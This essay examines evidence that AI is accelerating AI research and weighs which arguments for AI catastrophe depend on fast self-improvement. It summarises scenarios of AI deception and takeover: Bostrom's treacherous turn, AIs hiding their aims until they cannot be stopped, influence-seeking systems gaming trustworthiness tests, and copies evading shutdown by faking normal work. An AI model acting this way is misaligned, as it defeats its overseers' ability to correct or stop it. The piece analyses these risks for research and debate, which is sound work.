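Some evidence concerns research judgement, which is harder to automate than coding. When Anthropic compared choices that arise during AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made a better decision than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report a figure of 50% for Claude models released in 2025. The 64% result is a modest lead on individual decisions, and it doesn't show that Claude can run a research programme.

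OpenAI has published less evidence about how much AI is speeding up its research. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding systems internally had grown 100-fold in six months, which measures use rather than speedup. It aims to have, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so we can't tell from it whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind has sped up by as much.

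### Is the speed-up real, and is AI the cause?

Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. Work that is hard to define might not be improving any faster. Dean Ball's related objection is that people probably did most of the specifying. This is a good reason to doubt that AI could run the whole research process, but it doesn't count against the speed-up the index measures, because people can still make faster progress by specifying tasks well and handing them to AI.

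Speeding up a narrow range of tasks may be enough for self-improvement. Optimising algorithms is a fairly well-specified task, since a researcher can usually measure whether a change reduces the compute needed for training. But Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that systems good at such optimisation would be poor at finding the major breakthroughs that let models learn efficiently in new settings. Self-improvement would then produce a great deal of progress in optimising algorithms but few such breakthroughs.

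METR accepts that its baseline, Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look faster than it was. But METR's figure could also be too low, because some growth rates may have risen again recently and the index has at times grown more slowly than real-world effects. Nobody outside Anthropic has the data to weigh these considerations against each other.

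Another possibility is that much of the speed-up came from laboratories having more computing power to run experiments and the AI systems that help with research. METR's confident statement is only about training compute. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, suggests that AI companies use their systems with something like 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do. On this account, researchers at Anthropic are faster partly because the company lets them spend far more on AI labour.

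The reply is that researchers in 2023 would have had little use for large amounts of compute for running AI, because the models could not do the work. Better models made the spending worthwhile, so it seems fair to count the result as AI speeding up AI research. But the spending can't keep growing at this rate. OpenAI says the share of compute grew 100-fold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less, and it can't grow 100-fold again. If much of the recent acceleration came from moving chips to AI labour, it will be harder to repeat.

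### Why doubled progress may need ten times the labour

Overall progress depends on more than research labour, so speeding it up by a given factor requires speeding up researchers by a larger factor. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic project and has not seen the unredacted report.

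Her calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. She takes a doubling in the pace of capabilities to mean that effective compute is growing twice as fast. This holds only if an index point always corresponds to the same increase in effective compute, and Cunningham and colleagues find that the relationship between the index and compute has been close to constant over a wide range.

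Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better algorithms have to account for the whole increase in progress. If algorithms and training compute each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total means reaching four units. Compute still contributes one, so algorithms must contribute three, which is triple their earlier rate. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, algorithmic progress has to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable but widens the range to 2 to 3, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain. The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, with algorithms improving by a factor of 3 to 10 a year and training compute growing by a factor of 4 to 5, would mean algorithmic progress has to be 2.6 to 3.5 times as fast.

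Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that each can partly replace the other, which is the σ = 1 case from the discussion of bottlenecks. With experiment compute fixed, research output then rises with the square root of labour, so making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

METR's uncertainty and the weight of labour both make a large difference to the result. The table repeats the calculation for different values, assuming that algorithms and training compute previously contributed equally. The 1.7 row counts only the part of the 1.9-fold pace that METR attributes to AI.

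| Overall pace, compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed if it has two-thirds of the weight | Labour needed if it has half | Labour needed if it has one-third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 3.7 times | 5.8 times | 14 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 5 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 11 times | 25 times | 125 times |

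The calculation does not work if labour and experiments are poor substitutes. At σ = 0.5, unlimited labour can at most double research output, so AI labour could never have made algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast. METR's result would then need another explanation, such as faster growth in experiment compute, better use of each experiment, or a true acceleration near the bottom of METR's range.

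Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She estimates that the boost needed after several months at that pace is perhaps 10 times, and says that substantially more or less is plausible.

This last allowance is a judgement, and it looks small beside the usual estimates of diminishing returns. Suppose that algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year and that progress has been 2.5 times as fast for six months. They would now be about 2.3 times as efficient as on the old trend. If each further percentage gain gets harder in the same proportion, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, research output must be 2.5 × 2.3 times what it was to sustain that pace. That takes about 32 times as much labour (2.5 × 2.3, squared). If tenfold is right, either diminishing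 returns are milder than this or AI's part in the acceleration is smaller or more recent.

Cotra notes that her tenfold figure "lines up surprisingly well" with the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported. The match adds only a little support, because her assumptions allow anything from a few times to more than 30 times, and METR had good reasons to distrust the polls.

Cotra says a tenfold gain would be as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Giving each researcher nine colleagues would have a smaller effect, because ten people working together don't get ten times as much valuable work done. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved the same speed by hiring any number of people.

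### Why a speed-up does not show that it can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues published a rough test of this in September 2026, before METR's report. They estimate that one additional ECI point would have to raise research effort by 15% for acceleration to continue without growth in outside inputs.

The figure comes from two estimates. The first is that one point on the index corresponds to about 15% more effective compute, so a lab with a fixed training budget needs algorithms about 15% more efficient to gain a point. The second is that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, which implies that a 15% improvement in algorithms makes the next percentage gain about 15% harder. Progress therefore slows unless each new point brings at least 15% more research effort.

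To estimate the actual return, they compared two models 16 points apart, the weaker Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all, and an influential study published that July found that AI slowed them down. For the productivity gain, they used the fourfold figure that Anthropic staff had reported with Mythos Preview. A factor of four spread evenly over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

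The fourfold figure was probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also covers only human labour, while total research effort includes experiments. If we weight labour and experiments equally, as Cotra does, four times the labour would only double research effort, and the return would fall to about 4% per point.

Cotra's tenfold estimate can be tested the same way. Ten times the labour would raise research effort about 3.2 times, or about 7.5% per point over 16 points. The return per point would be lower if Anthropic's newest internal models are more than 16 points ahead. So even if Cotra is right about labour, the average return since early 2025 would be half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

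But an average can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be increasing, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Staff said in a poll that their productivity had doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. If they were right and labour had half the weight, the latest return would exceed the threshold of 15% per point if the newer model was less than about 2.5 points better. If research depended on labour alone, the limit would be about 5 points. Poll answers are poor evidence that the return is this high, but the example shows how a laboratory could cross the threshold while its two-year average remained well below it.

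The threshold may now be higher. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research inputs were still tripling each year, because they didn't know how much laboratories spend on running AI for research. If that spending is now large and growing as fast as OpenAI's statement suggests, inputs are growing much faster than they assumed. The same algorithmic progress would then imply lower returns to research, and each point would have to bring more than 15%. Their method also works best when growth is steady, and it is no longer safe to assume that Anthropic's growth is.

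METR's measurement only compares one pace of progress with another, so a year at double the earlier pace is equally consistent with the start of a runaway process and with the temporary burst that a sudden supply of AI labour brings even when returns are small. Inputs were also not held fixed during that year. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not continued growth, and frontier laboratories had been increasing their total staff two- to threefold each year.

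The strongest evidence against a brief burst is METR's report that it saw no strongly diminishing returns. METR therefore warns of a significant risk of even faster acceleration. A brief burst should eventually show signs of fading in Anthropic's records. But Anthropic removed METR's analysis of bottlenecks from the public version of the report, and a burst may not have begun to fade if better models and more compute are still sustaining it.

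### The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year

If AI keeps improving, it will speed up researchers more than it does today, and they will produce the next improvements sooner. Cotra writes in her forecast that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She adds that METR's findings, taken at face value, suggest much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected, including the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress.

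The forecast depends mostly on whether Anthropic's pace keeps increasing. If the company stays at its doubled pace, the next year would bring two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles every six months from here, the year would bring a little over four years of progress, and if it doubles every three months, nearly eleven. METR's 1.9 is an average for the whole year since October 2025, so it doesn't show which of these paths the company is on.

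Development cycles might be short enough for several rounds of feedback. Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models in July, between August and September, and between September and October. A cycle of one or two months would allow six or more generations a year, although each would need to improve enough on the last to make the next one easier to develop.

Other extrapolations give somewhat later dates. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's automation index and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Even if research were fully automated, it might not keep speeding up.

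Recent forecasts of acceleration were too cautious, if METR's central estimate is right. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. In a METR study from August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 8%. A doubling at one company, three years before that deadline, is a reason to raise those probabilities. It is much weaker evidence for superintelligence by late 2027, which would require the return on each new model to rise past the threshold and stay there.

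## Which arguments for AI catastrophe depend on fast self-improvement?

If the return on each new model rose past the threshold and stayed there, AI could far surpass human ability before governments or rival laboratories had time to respond. The best-known arguments for AI catastrophe start from that possibility. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) set out an early version, and *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gave a book-length one. In both, an AI improves very quickly and gets far ahead of every rival before its makers have worked out how to give it safe goals, and people get no second chance to do so.

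### The classic argument, premise by premise

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries, according to *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on his book. Like the later growth models, his account weighs effort against difficulty. It defines the speed of improvement as the effort going into a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve.

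Yudkowsky illustrates the importance of speed with the first nuclear reactor, though he warns against treating it as an argument by analogy. In Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and output doubled every two minutes. Fermi could shut it down after 28 minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged late, which slowed the reaction. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. A process in which each cycle produces slightly more than the last can therefore leave people plenty of time or almost none, depending on how long each cycle takes.

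The second premise is that one system gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage over all the others. In Yudkowsky's most extreme scenario, the leading project starts only seven days ahead of its nearest competitor. Its AI then improves so sharply that this small lead becomes a very large technological one, and the AI can shut down or restrict any competitor.

The third premise concerns goals, and Yudkowsky supports it with three theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. The complexity of value thesis is that human values contain too much information for an instruction such as "make humans happy" to capture. Instrumental convergence means that AIs with very different goals would still seek matter and energy, so even an AI that was indifferent to people could harm them by taking what they need to live.

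None of these theses depends on how fast AI improves. An AI that took fifty years to build could still have the wrong goals. Speed matters, though, because the designers have to finish their work before they lose control of the AI. Yudkowsky thinks partial success is worth little, and compares it to dialing nine-tenths of his phone number correctly, which doesn't reach someone 90% similar to him.

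The last premise is that people can't correct a failure. Bostrom argues that an AI with harmful goals would have reason to behave well while people could still stop it, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. He calls the later change in its behaviour a treacherous turn. Fast self-improvement would give people less time to catch the deception, but an AI that improved slowly could also wait until people could no longer stop it.

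| Premise | Does it need high returns? | What else could make it true |
|---|---|---|
| AI quickly goes far beyond human ability | Usually | A single major discovery, or a large stock of chips that a new program can suddenly use |
| One system gets far ahead | No, but high returns make it much more likely | A long lead, good secrecy or slow rivals |
| The system has goals that would harm people | No | Training that doesn't give developers control over goals |
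| Developers don't fix the goals in time | Partly | A problem too hard to solve on any realistic schedule |
| People get no second attempt | No, but high returns leave fewer chances to catch a problem | An AI that hides its aims until people can't stop it |

Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, maps Bostrom's reasoning and states its central thesis as the claim that an intelligence explosion is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of one. Evidence that self-improvement yields small returns would not refute the claim about what follows an explosion, but it would give people much less reason to worry about it. Yudkowsky thinks high returns make the outcome depend more on what people do beforehand, but he also does not say that they make disaster certain.

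### How faster AI research could raise the risk

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives four reasons why recursive self-improvement might be dangerous, and some of them apply even if progress speeds up only once.

One argument is that progress in AI capabilities may speed up more than the work that makes AI safe, including alignment research, deliberation inside AI companies and society's efforts to understand what is happening. Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research four times as fast. Each step in capability then comes with only 40% as much safety research as before. The imbalance can also arise with smaller speedups. If capability research becomes twice as fast and safety research only 20% faster, each step comes with 60% as much safety research as before.

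Rapid technological progress would make some decisions harder even if every AI had safe goals. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress happening in a few years. Decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracy and the moral status of digital beings would come in rapid succession, and many would be hard to reverse. If the century of progress took five years, people would have one-twentieth of the usual time for each decision.

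Ord also worries that one unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Yudkowsky's account of goals would explain why. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would keep that goal, because changing it would lead to fewer paperclips, and for the same reason it would want its successors to share the goal. If auditors examined a laboratory's models once a year and a new generation appeared every two months, the corruption could pass through six generations between audits.

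Such an AI would have its own alignment problem, however. Yudkowsky thinks it is difficult in practice to keep an AI's preferences stable while it improves itself. An AI that didn't know how to do this might hold off on improving itself, which would give people more time. Or it might produce a successor that shared neither its preferences nor people's, which would leave people no safer.

The third danger is that larger jumps between systems leave society no chance to learn from the harms of intermediate ones. A company could keep each jump small by releasing models more often, but some harms take time to appear. Suppose a model's effect on fraud takes a year to show up in official statistics. If AI progress were ten times faster than before and the company released a model every month, it would have released twelve newer models by then. The latest would be ahead of the model in the statistics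 by what used to be ten years of progress.

Finally, faster progress widens the gap between a leader and its rivals. Suppose a rival is six months behind when the leader builds an AI that makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the rival builds an equally good AI, the leader has made as much progress as would previously have taken five years. Both then move at the faster pace, so the rival remains six months behind, but that lag now amounts to five years of progress at the old pace.

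If algorithms used to triple in efficiency each year, a six-month lead would have made the leader's algorithms 1.7 times as efficient as the rival's. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead would make them 243 times as efficient. If the pace only doubled, as METR estimates for Anthropic, the lead would be worth one year of progress at the old pace, and the leader's algorithms would be three times as efficient.

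In that example, the pace changes once. If self-improvement keeps changing the pace, the lead depends on the exponent r from the growth models. Progress accelerates when r is above 1. The table assumes that both laboratories follow the same path six months apart and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| r | Leader's advantage after its first doubling | After its third | After its seventh |
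|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.37 times | 1.16 times | 1.04 times |
| 1 | 1.41 times | 1.41 times | 1.41 times |
| 1.5 | 1.46 times | 2 times | 7 times |

With small returns, the rival almost catches up in capability while staying six months behind, whereas high returns turn the same six months into a growing advantage. The second premise of the classic argument therefore depends heavily on returns when the initial lead is short.

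### When does a lead become decisive?

These calculations leave out copying. In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, and they disagreed in part about how far improvements would spread. Yudkowsky later argued that although knowledge builds on itself, the most advanced country doesn't keep moving further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge that others had already produced.

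Chimpanzees couldn't copy the genetic changes that made early humans more intelligent, so they fell further behind. The leading AI laboratory's advantage will also grow if laboratories are more like separate species, but copying will narrow it if they are more like countries. Yudkowsky leaned towards the species comparison, mostly because he expected very high returns, but also because AI designs at the time were too different for laboratories to exchange improvements easily. He conceded that open-source chess programs had made him take the country comparison more seriously.

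The argument that AI developers will copy each other's advances looks stronger now than in 2013, because the leading laboratories all train large neural networks and researchers move between laboratories. But if progress were ten times faster than before, a company that kept its best methods secret for even six months could still gain a great deal.

It is harder to say how much of an advantage would be enough to dominate the world. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), another part of the reading group, Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. He wrote that a thousandfold rise in productivity would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and that even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. A company that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold rise to reach the same output.

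Another commenter had argued that a project wouldn't need most of the world's output if it could steal resources or take control of armies. Christiano replied that he thought AI was better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than to lose their own to it. But he allowed that if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they came as a surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

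Participants also argued about the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires. A few hundred soldiers defeated empires of millions, but they had help from disease and many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* project, pointed out that an AI could have allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge. An AI's own share of the economy may therefore be a poor guide to how much it could take.

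### What Yudkowsky and Christiano predicted

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. *Takeoff Speeds* defines takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year.

Christiano expected a slow takeoff in this sense because weaker AI should come first and already be very valuable. According to the common-sense argument in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, if people can build something impressive now, they could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and investors would have had good reason to pay for it. Christiano applied the same logic to self-improvement. If one system could go through an intelligence explosion in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month and would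 have finished first.

He also predicted that coding assistants would start out poor, improve steadily and make programming much faster well before any catastrophe. He thought AI might double the speed of the whole field's research, double it again six months later, and again three months after that. He expected spending on AI research and hardware to reach trillions of dollars.

Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. One reason was regulation. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he argued, but companies need years to get permission to sell it, so powerful AI might change a laboratory long before it changed economic output. He also thought that small changes in design could have enormous effects. A nuclear chain reaction dies out if its neutron multiplication factor is 0.999 but grows if it is 1.001, and chimpanzees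 have most of the human brain's design but far less than a tenth of humanity's impact.

Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that AI developers, unlike evolution, are trying to produce something useful, so they should find the useful abilities early and improve them step by step. Yudkowsky replied that this shows only that AI could develop differently from human intelligence. He expected the decisive system to be an odd prototype outside the main line of investment, as the Wright brothers' aircraft was. He thought one company might spend a billion dollars on the right method before anyone else had spent a hundred million.

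Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find something to bet on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted extraordinary events at the end but nothing unusual beforehand. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two.

The years since then fit Christiano's account of the lead-up to powerful AI better. AI gave programmers little clear help in early 2025, and by late 2026 it seemed to account for much of a doubling in Anthropic's pace, still mostly by assisting people. Yudkowsky's view also allows for gradual improvement like this, so it isn't strong evidence against the ending he predicted. The four-year doubling of world output that Christiano predicted hasn't happened.

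Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "slow". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists Christiano's test alongside Bostrom's categories. A five-year takeoff that passed Christiano's test would be slow by his definition and moderate by Bostrom's. Christiano also said that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

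### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

Several critics have argued that the classic case for AI catastrophe depends on a sudden jump in capability that its supporters never showed to be likely. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* identifies a very rapid takeoff as Bostrom's main reason for thinking a superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2020 that if AI improves smoothly, problems such as deception should appear first in weaker systems, where developers can study them.

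Tom Adamczewski traced how the case for AI risk changed in *A Shift in Arguments for AI Risk* (2019). Early arguments relied on a discontinuity, meaning a sudden break from the earlier trend, while many later ones did not. He thought that people who had dropped the discontinuity still needed to explain carefully why the danger remained. This is fair, because the new premises may not support the same conclusion as well as the old ones did.

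Bostrom allowed that the leading project might gain a decisive strategic advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast", as quoted in Productivity Readers' 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*. The summary adds that a lead of several months might be enough. The lead calculation supports him if takeoff takes a year or two and returns are high, but much less if takeoff takes thirty years, because rivals would have time to copy almost anything.

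AI progress can be gradual and still very fast. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* discusses Tom Davidson's forecast, in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Researchers would have many intermediate systems but only a few months to learn from each.

Garfinkel's objection is therefore strongest against an overnight jump in AI capabilities. Its strength against a four-year takeoff depends on how quickly problems in weaker systems become apparent and how quickly developers can respond.

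### Could diminishing returns defeat it?

Another objection to the classic argument is that self-improvement would not produce rapid growth at all. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle". On many problems, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If self-improvement works the same way, an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself would get a return of only log(w). If w is 100, the first return is 4.61 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting it raises the return to 4.65, and after that the return hardly changes.

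If returns to intelligence diminished as steeply as this objection claims, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would produce only slightly more science than one. Yudkowsky replies that he would then expect human evolution to have slowed sharply, but the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It is also weak evidence about returns above the human level, which evolution has never reached.

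The philosopher David Thorstad made the fullest case for diminishing returns in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argued that ideas get harder to find, that progress runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, and that large improvements in hardware may bring much smaller gains in intelligence. For example, he cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

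The example shows that research got harder, not that returns were small. Chip density doubled about twenty times over those four decades, while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. Dividing the doublings in density by the doublings in researchers, as the growth models do, gives a ratio of nearly 5. Any ratio above 1 is enough for acceleration if AI can supply all the researchers.

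Thorstad's point about hardware and intelligence still holds despite this reply. Denser chips could set off an intelligence explosion only if they also made AI systems much better at designing chips, and companies would still have to build the factories. If denser chips improve AI's design ability only a little, chips can keep getting better for decades without AI taking over their development. The relevant evidence is how much AI research improves as AI improves, which the uncertain measurements at Anthropic were meant to establish.

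Small returns also don't rule out a temporary burst of progress when AIs first start doing research. If a laboratory were already close to building an AI that people couldn't control, that burst might be enough for it to build one. Thorstad's case is strong against growth that continues without limit, but weaker against a temporary acceleration.

### Does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* need an explosion?

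In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. Some reviewers thought the book still relied on the older idea of a sudden leap in AI capabilities. One of them, Clara Collier, also objected in *Asterisk* magazine that the book did little to defend that idea.

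The title is a claim about what happens after someone builds a superintelligence, so it doesn't depend on how the system was built. Suppose that human researchers took thirty years to build a system far more capable than all of humanity, with no help from AI. If it had harmful goals and people couldn't stop it, its slow development would not save anyone.

Yudkowsky had already taken this position in his conversation with Christiano. He imagined AI doubling the world economy over four years before a more capable system arrived, and wrote, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." He also expected abrupt and fatal behaviour in a world where many companies reached advanced AI through a long series of small innovations, but left the explanation for a later discussion.

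He did give one argument for why smooth progress could end abruptly. An AI that could hide 95% of what its actions meant would avoid doing anything suspicious, because its operators would probably catch it, but it would lose that reason to wait once it was certain it could hide everything. A small gain in ability could thus change its behaviour completely, without an intelligence explosion.

The argument requires every earlier AI with harmful goals to judge its own abilities well enough to wait. Suppose each generation before the dangerous one had an independent 20% chance of acting too early and getting caught. The chance of no early failure would be 64% with two such generations and about 11% with ten. A long takeoff with many systems would therefore give developers more opportunities to learn from a failure, although slower progress doesn't necessarily mean more generations, and developers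 might not learn the right lesson.

The reviewers therefore have reason to question the book's confidence. Its warning about a system far more capable than humans doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but its claim that people will have to succeed on the first attempt is easier to believe if little time passes between the last AI they can correct and the first one they can't. Someone who expects small returns from self-improvement can accept that a misaligned superintelligence would be deadly and still expect its builders to have had years of practice on weaker systems.

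## Which dangers remain without fast self-improvement?

People could still lose control of AI after years of practice on weaker systems, though the practice would make a catastrophe less likely. Most accounts of how this might happen require AI to become very capable eventually, but don't require this to happen quickly. If small returns to self-improvement only delay very capable AI, they also only delay the danger. The danger would disappear only if AI stopped improving before it became capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

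### Getting what people can measure

Christiano, who argued in his debate with Yudkowsky that a slow takeoff was more likely, thought that a slow one could still end badly. His *What failure looks like* (2019) begins with the gap between what people want and what they can measure. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevented. Machine learning works by trial and error, so it would be better at reducing reports than at preventing crime, and one way to reduce reports is to discourage victims from making them.

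In one scenario, companies, police forces and governments all give AI systems measurable targets. At first, people notice when a target leads to bad behaviour and change it. As institutions become more complex, people need AI to work out the corrections too, and that AI also pursues measurable targets. Eventually human reasoning can't compete with manipulation that AI has refined over millions of attempts, and reforms fail because the systems work against them. People do get richer for a while, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

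The second half of Christiano's account concerns AI systems that seek influence for their own ends. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and a system seeking influence would score well, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility. Testing for trustworthiness could make this worse by rewarding systems that are good at seeming trustworthy. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Developers change their models gradually, so a model might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

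Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as people could replace them. But society might come to rely so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack could cause a few systems to fail, and the disruption would expose others to conditions they had never encountered in training. Influence-seeking systems would then gain more by taking what they could than by cooperating. Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure.

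Paul Christiano's "What failure looks like" warns that AI may pursue measurable targets in place of what people want, and that some AI systems may come to seek influence. Christiano thinks fast progress makes both problems worse, but writes, "I'm scared even if we have several years." With a very fast takeoff, he expects much the same problems to occur inside one laboratory. If self-improvement brought only small returns, people would have more time to find better targets and study influence-seeking, but companies would still want to use AI wherever it improved their measured results.

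### Losing influence while AI follows instructions

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour equals about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending equals about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI that was better and cheaper than people at almost everything would remove most of that need.

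Competition pushes companies to leave decisions to AI, because those that insist on human decisions fall behind. Workers stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes employers depend on AI sooner. As wages shrink, governments raise more of their revenue from AI profits and have less reason to care whether citizens are educated or satisfied. AI also changes culture by producing more of what people read and watch and by becoming a companion or adviser to many of them.

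This may not feel like a loss at first. If the economy grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60% to 6%, workers as a group still earn as much as before, but the share of economic activity they direct falls to a tenth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so that people can't afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

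Governments could respond by taxing AI companies and sharing the money with citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. The comparison lends their argument some support but doesn't settle it. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, although it already had strong institutions and its government still needed people to run the country.

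Slower progress would help, since laws and customs take time to change. But a company that loses business to an automated rival has the same reason to automate whether that rival appears after two years or after twenty. The argument depends much more on how completely AI can replace people than on how AI became able to replace them.

### Many copies of a human-level system

AI systems might also take power by force. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky assumes that AIs have decided to overthrow humanity together and considers whether they could succeed if none of them was much more capable than a person. He concludes that they could, because there might be so many of them.

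Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky used cost estimates from an earlier report by Cotra to calculate that the chips needed to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Two million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 100 million people.

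This workforce of AI copies could appear suddenly even if returns to self-improvement were small. The copies might do little to improve the next model and still be good at earning money or finding security holes. People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could persuade human allies to rent other servers, or make it look as if they were working normally.

Karnofsky's argument is about what the AIs could do, and he leaves their reasons for doing it to later posts. Copies of one model would probably share any flaw in its goals, so it is plausible that they would act together. It is less clear why models from competing companies would join them. Karnofsky dismisses the idea that many competing AIs would keep each other in check, but only for the case where they are willing to side with each other against people.

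### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a more complete argument, in which each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true. He says he does not assume a fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion or a single leading actor. Small returns to self-improvement would still weaken some of his premises.

Carlsmith's opening premise is that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how to gain power. Small returns make this less likely because they slow progress. But if such systems arrived in 2080, the danger would remain even though the premise would be false. Carlsmith notes that his main arguments don't need a particular date.

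The next premise, that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy these systems, hardly depends on the returns to self-improvement. Even if AI were useless for improving AI, it could still make money, design vaccines and win wars.

Carlsmith then claims that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that sometimes do but look attractive to deploy. Small returns to self-improvement weaken this premise somewhat because they give researchers more time to work on the technical problem before the dangerous systems exist, though they don't make the problem itself any easier.

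The fourth premise is that some deployed systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage in total. Small returns to self-improvement give developers longer to learn from minor failures, but if no company pulls ahead, more companies end up with dangerous systems. Carlsmith argues that having more developers makes it more likely that one of them is careless. If each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10% with two developers and 64% with twenty.

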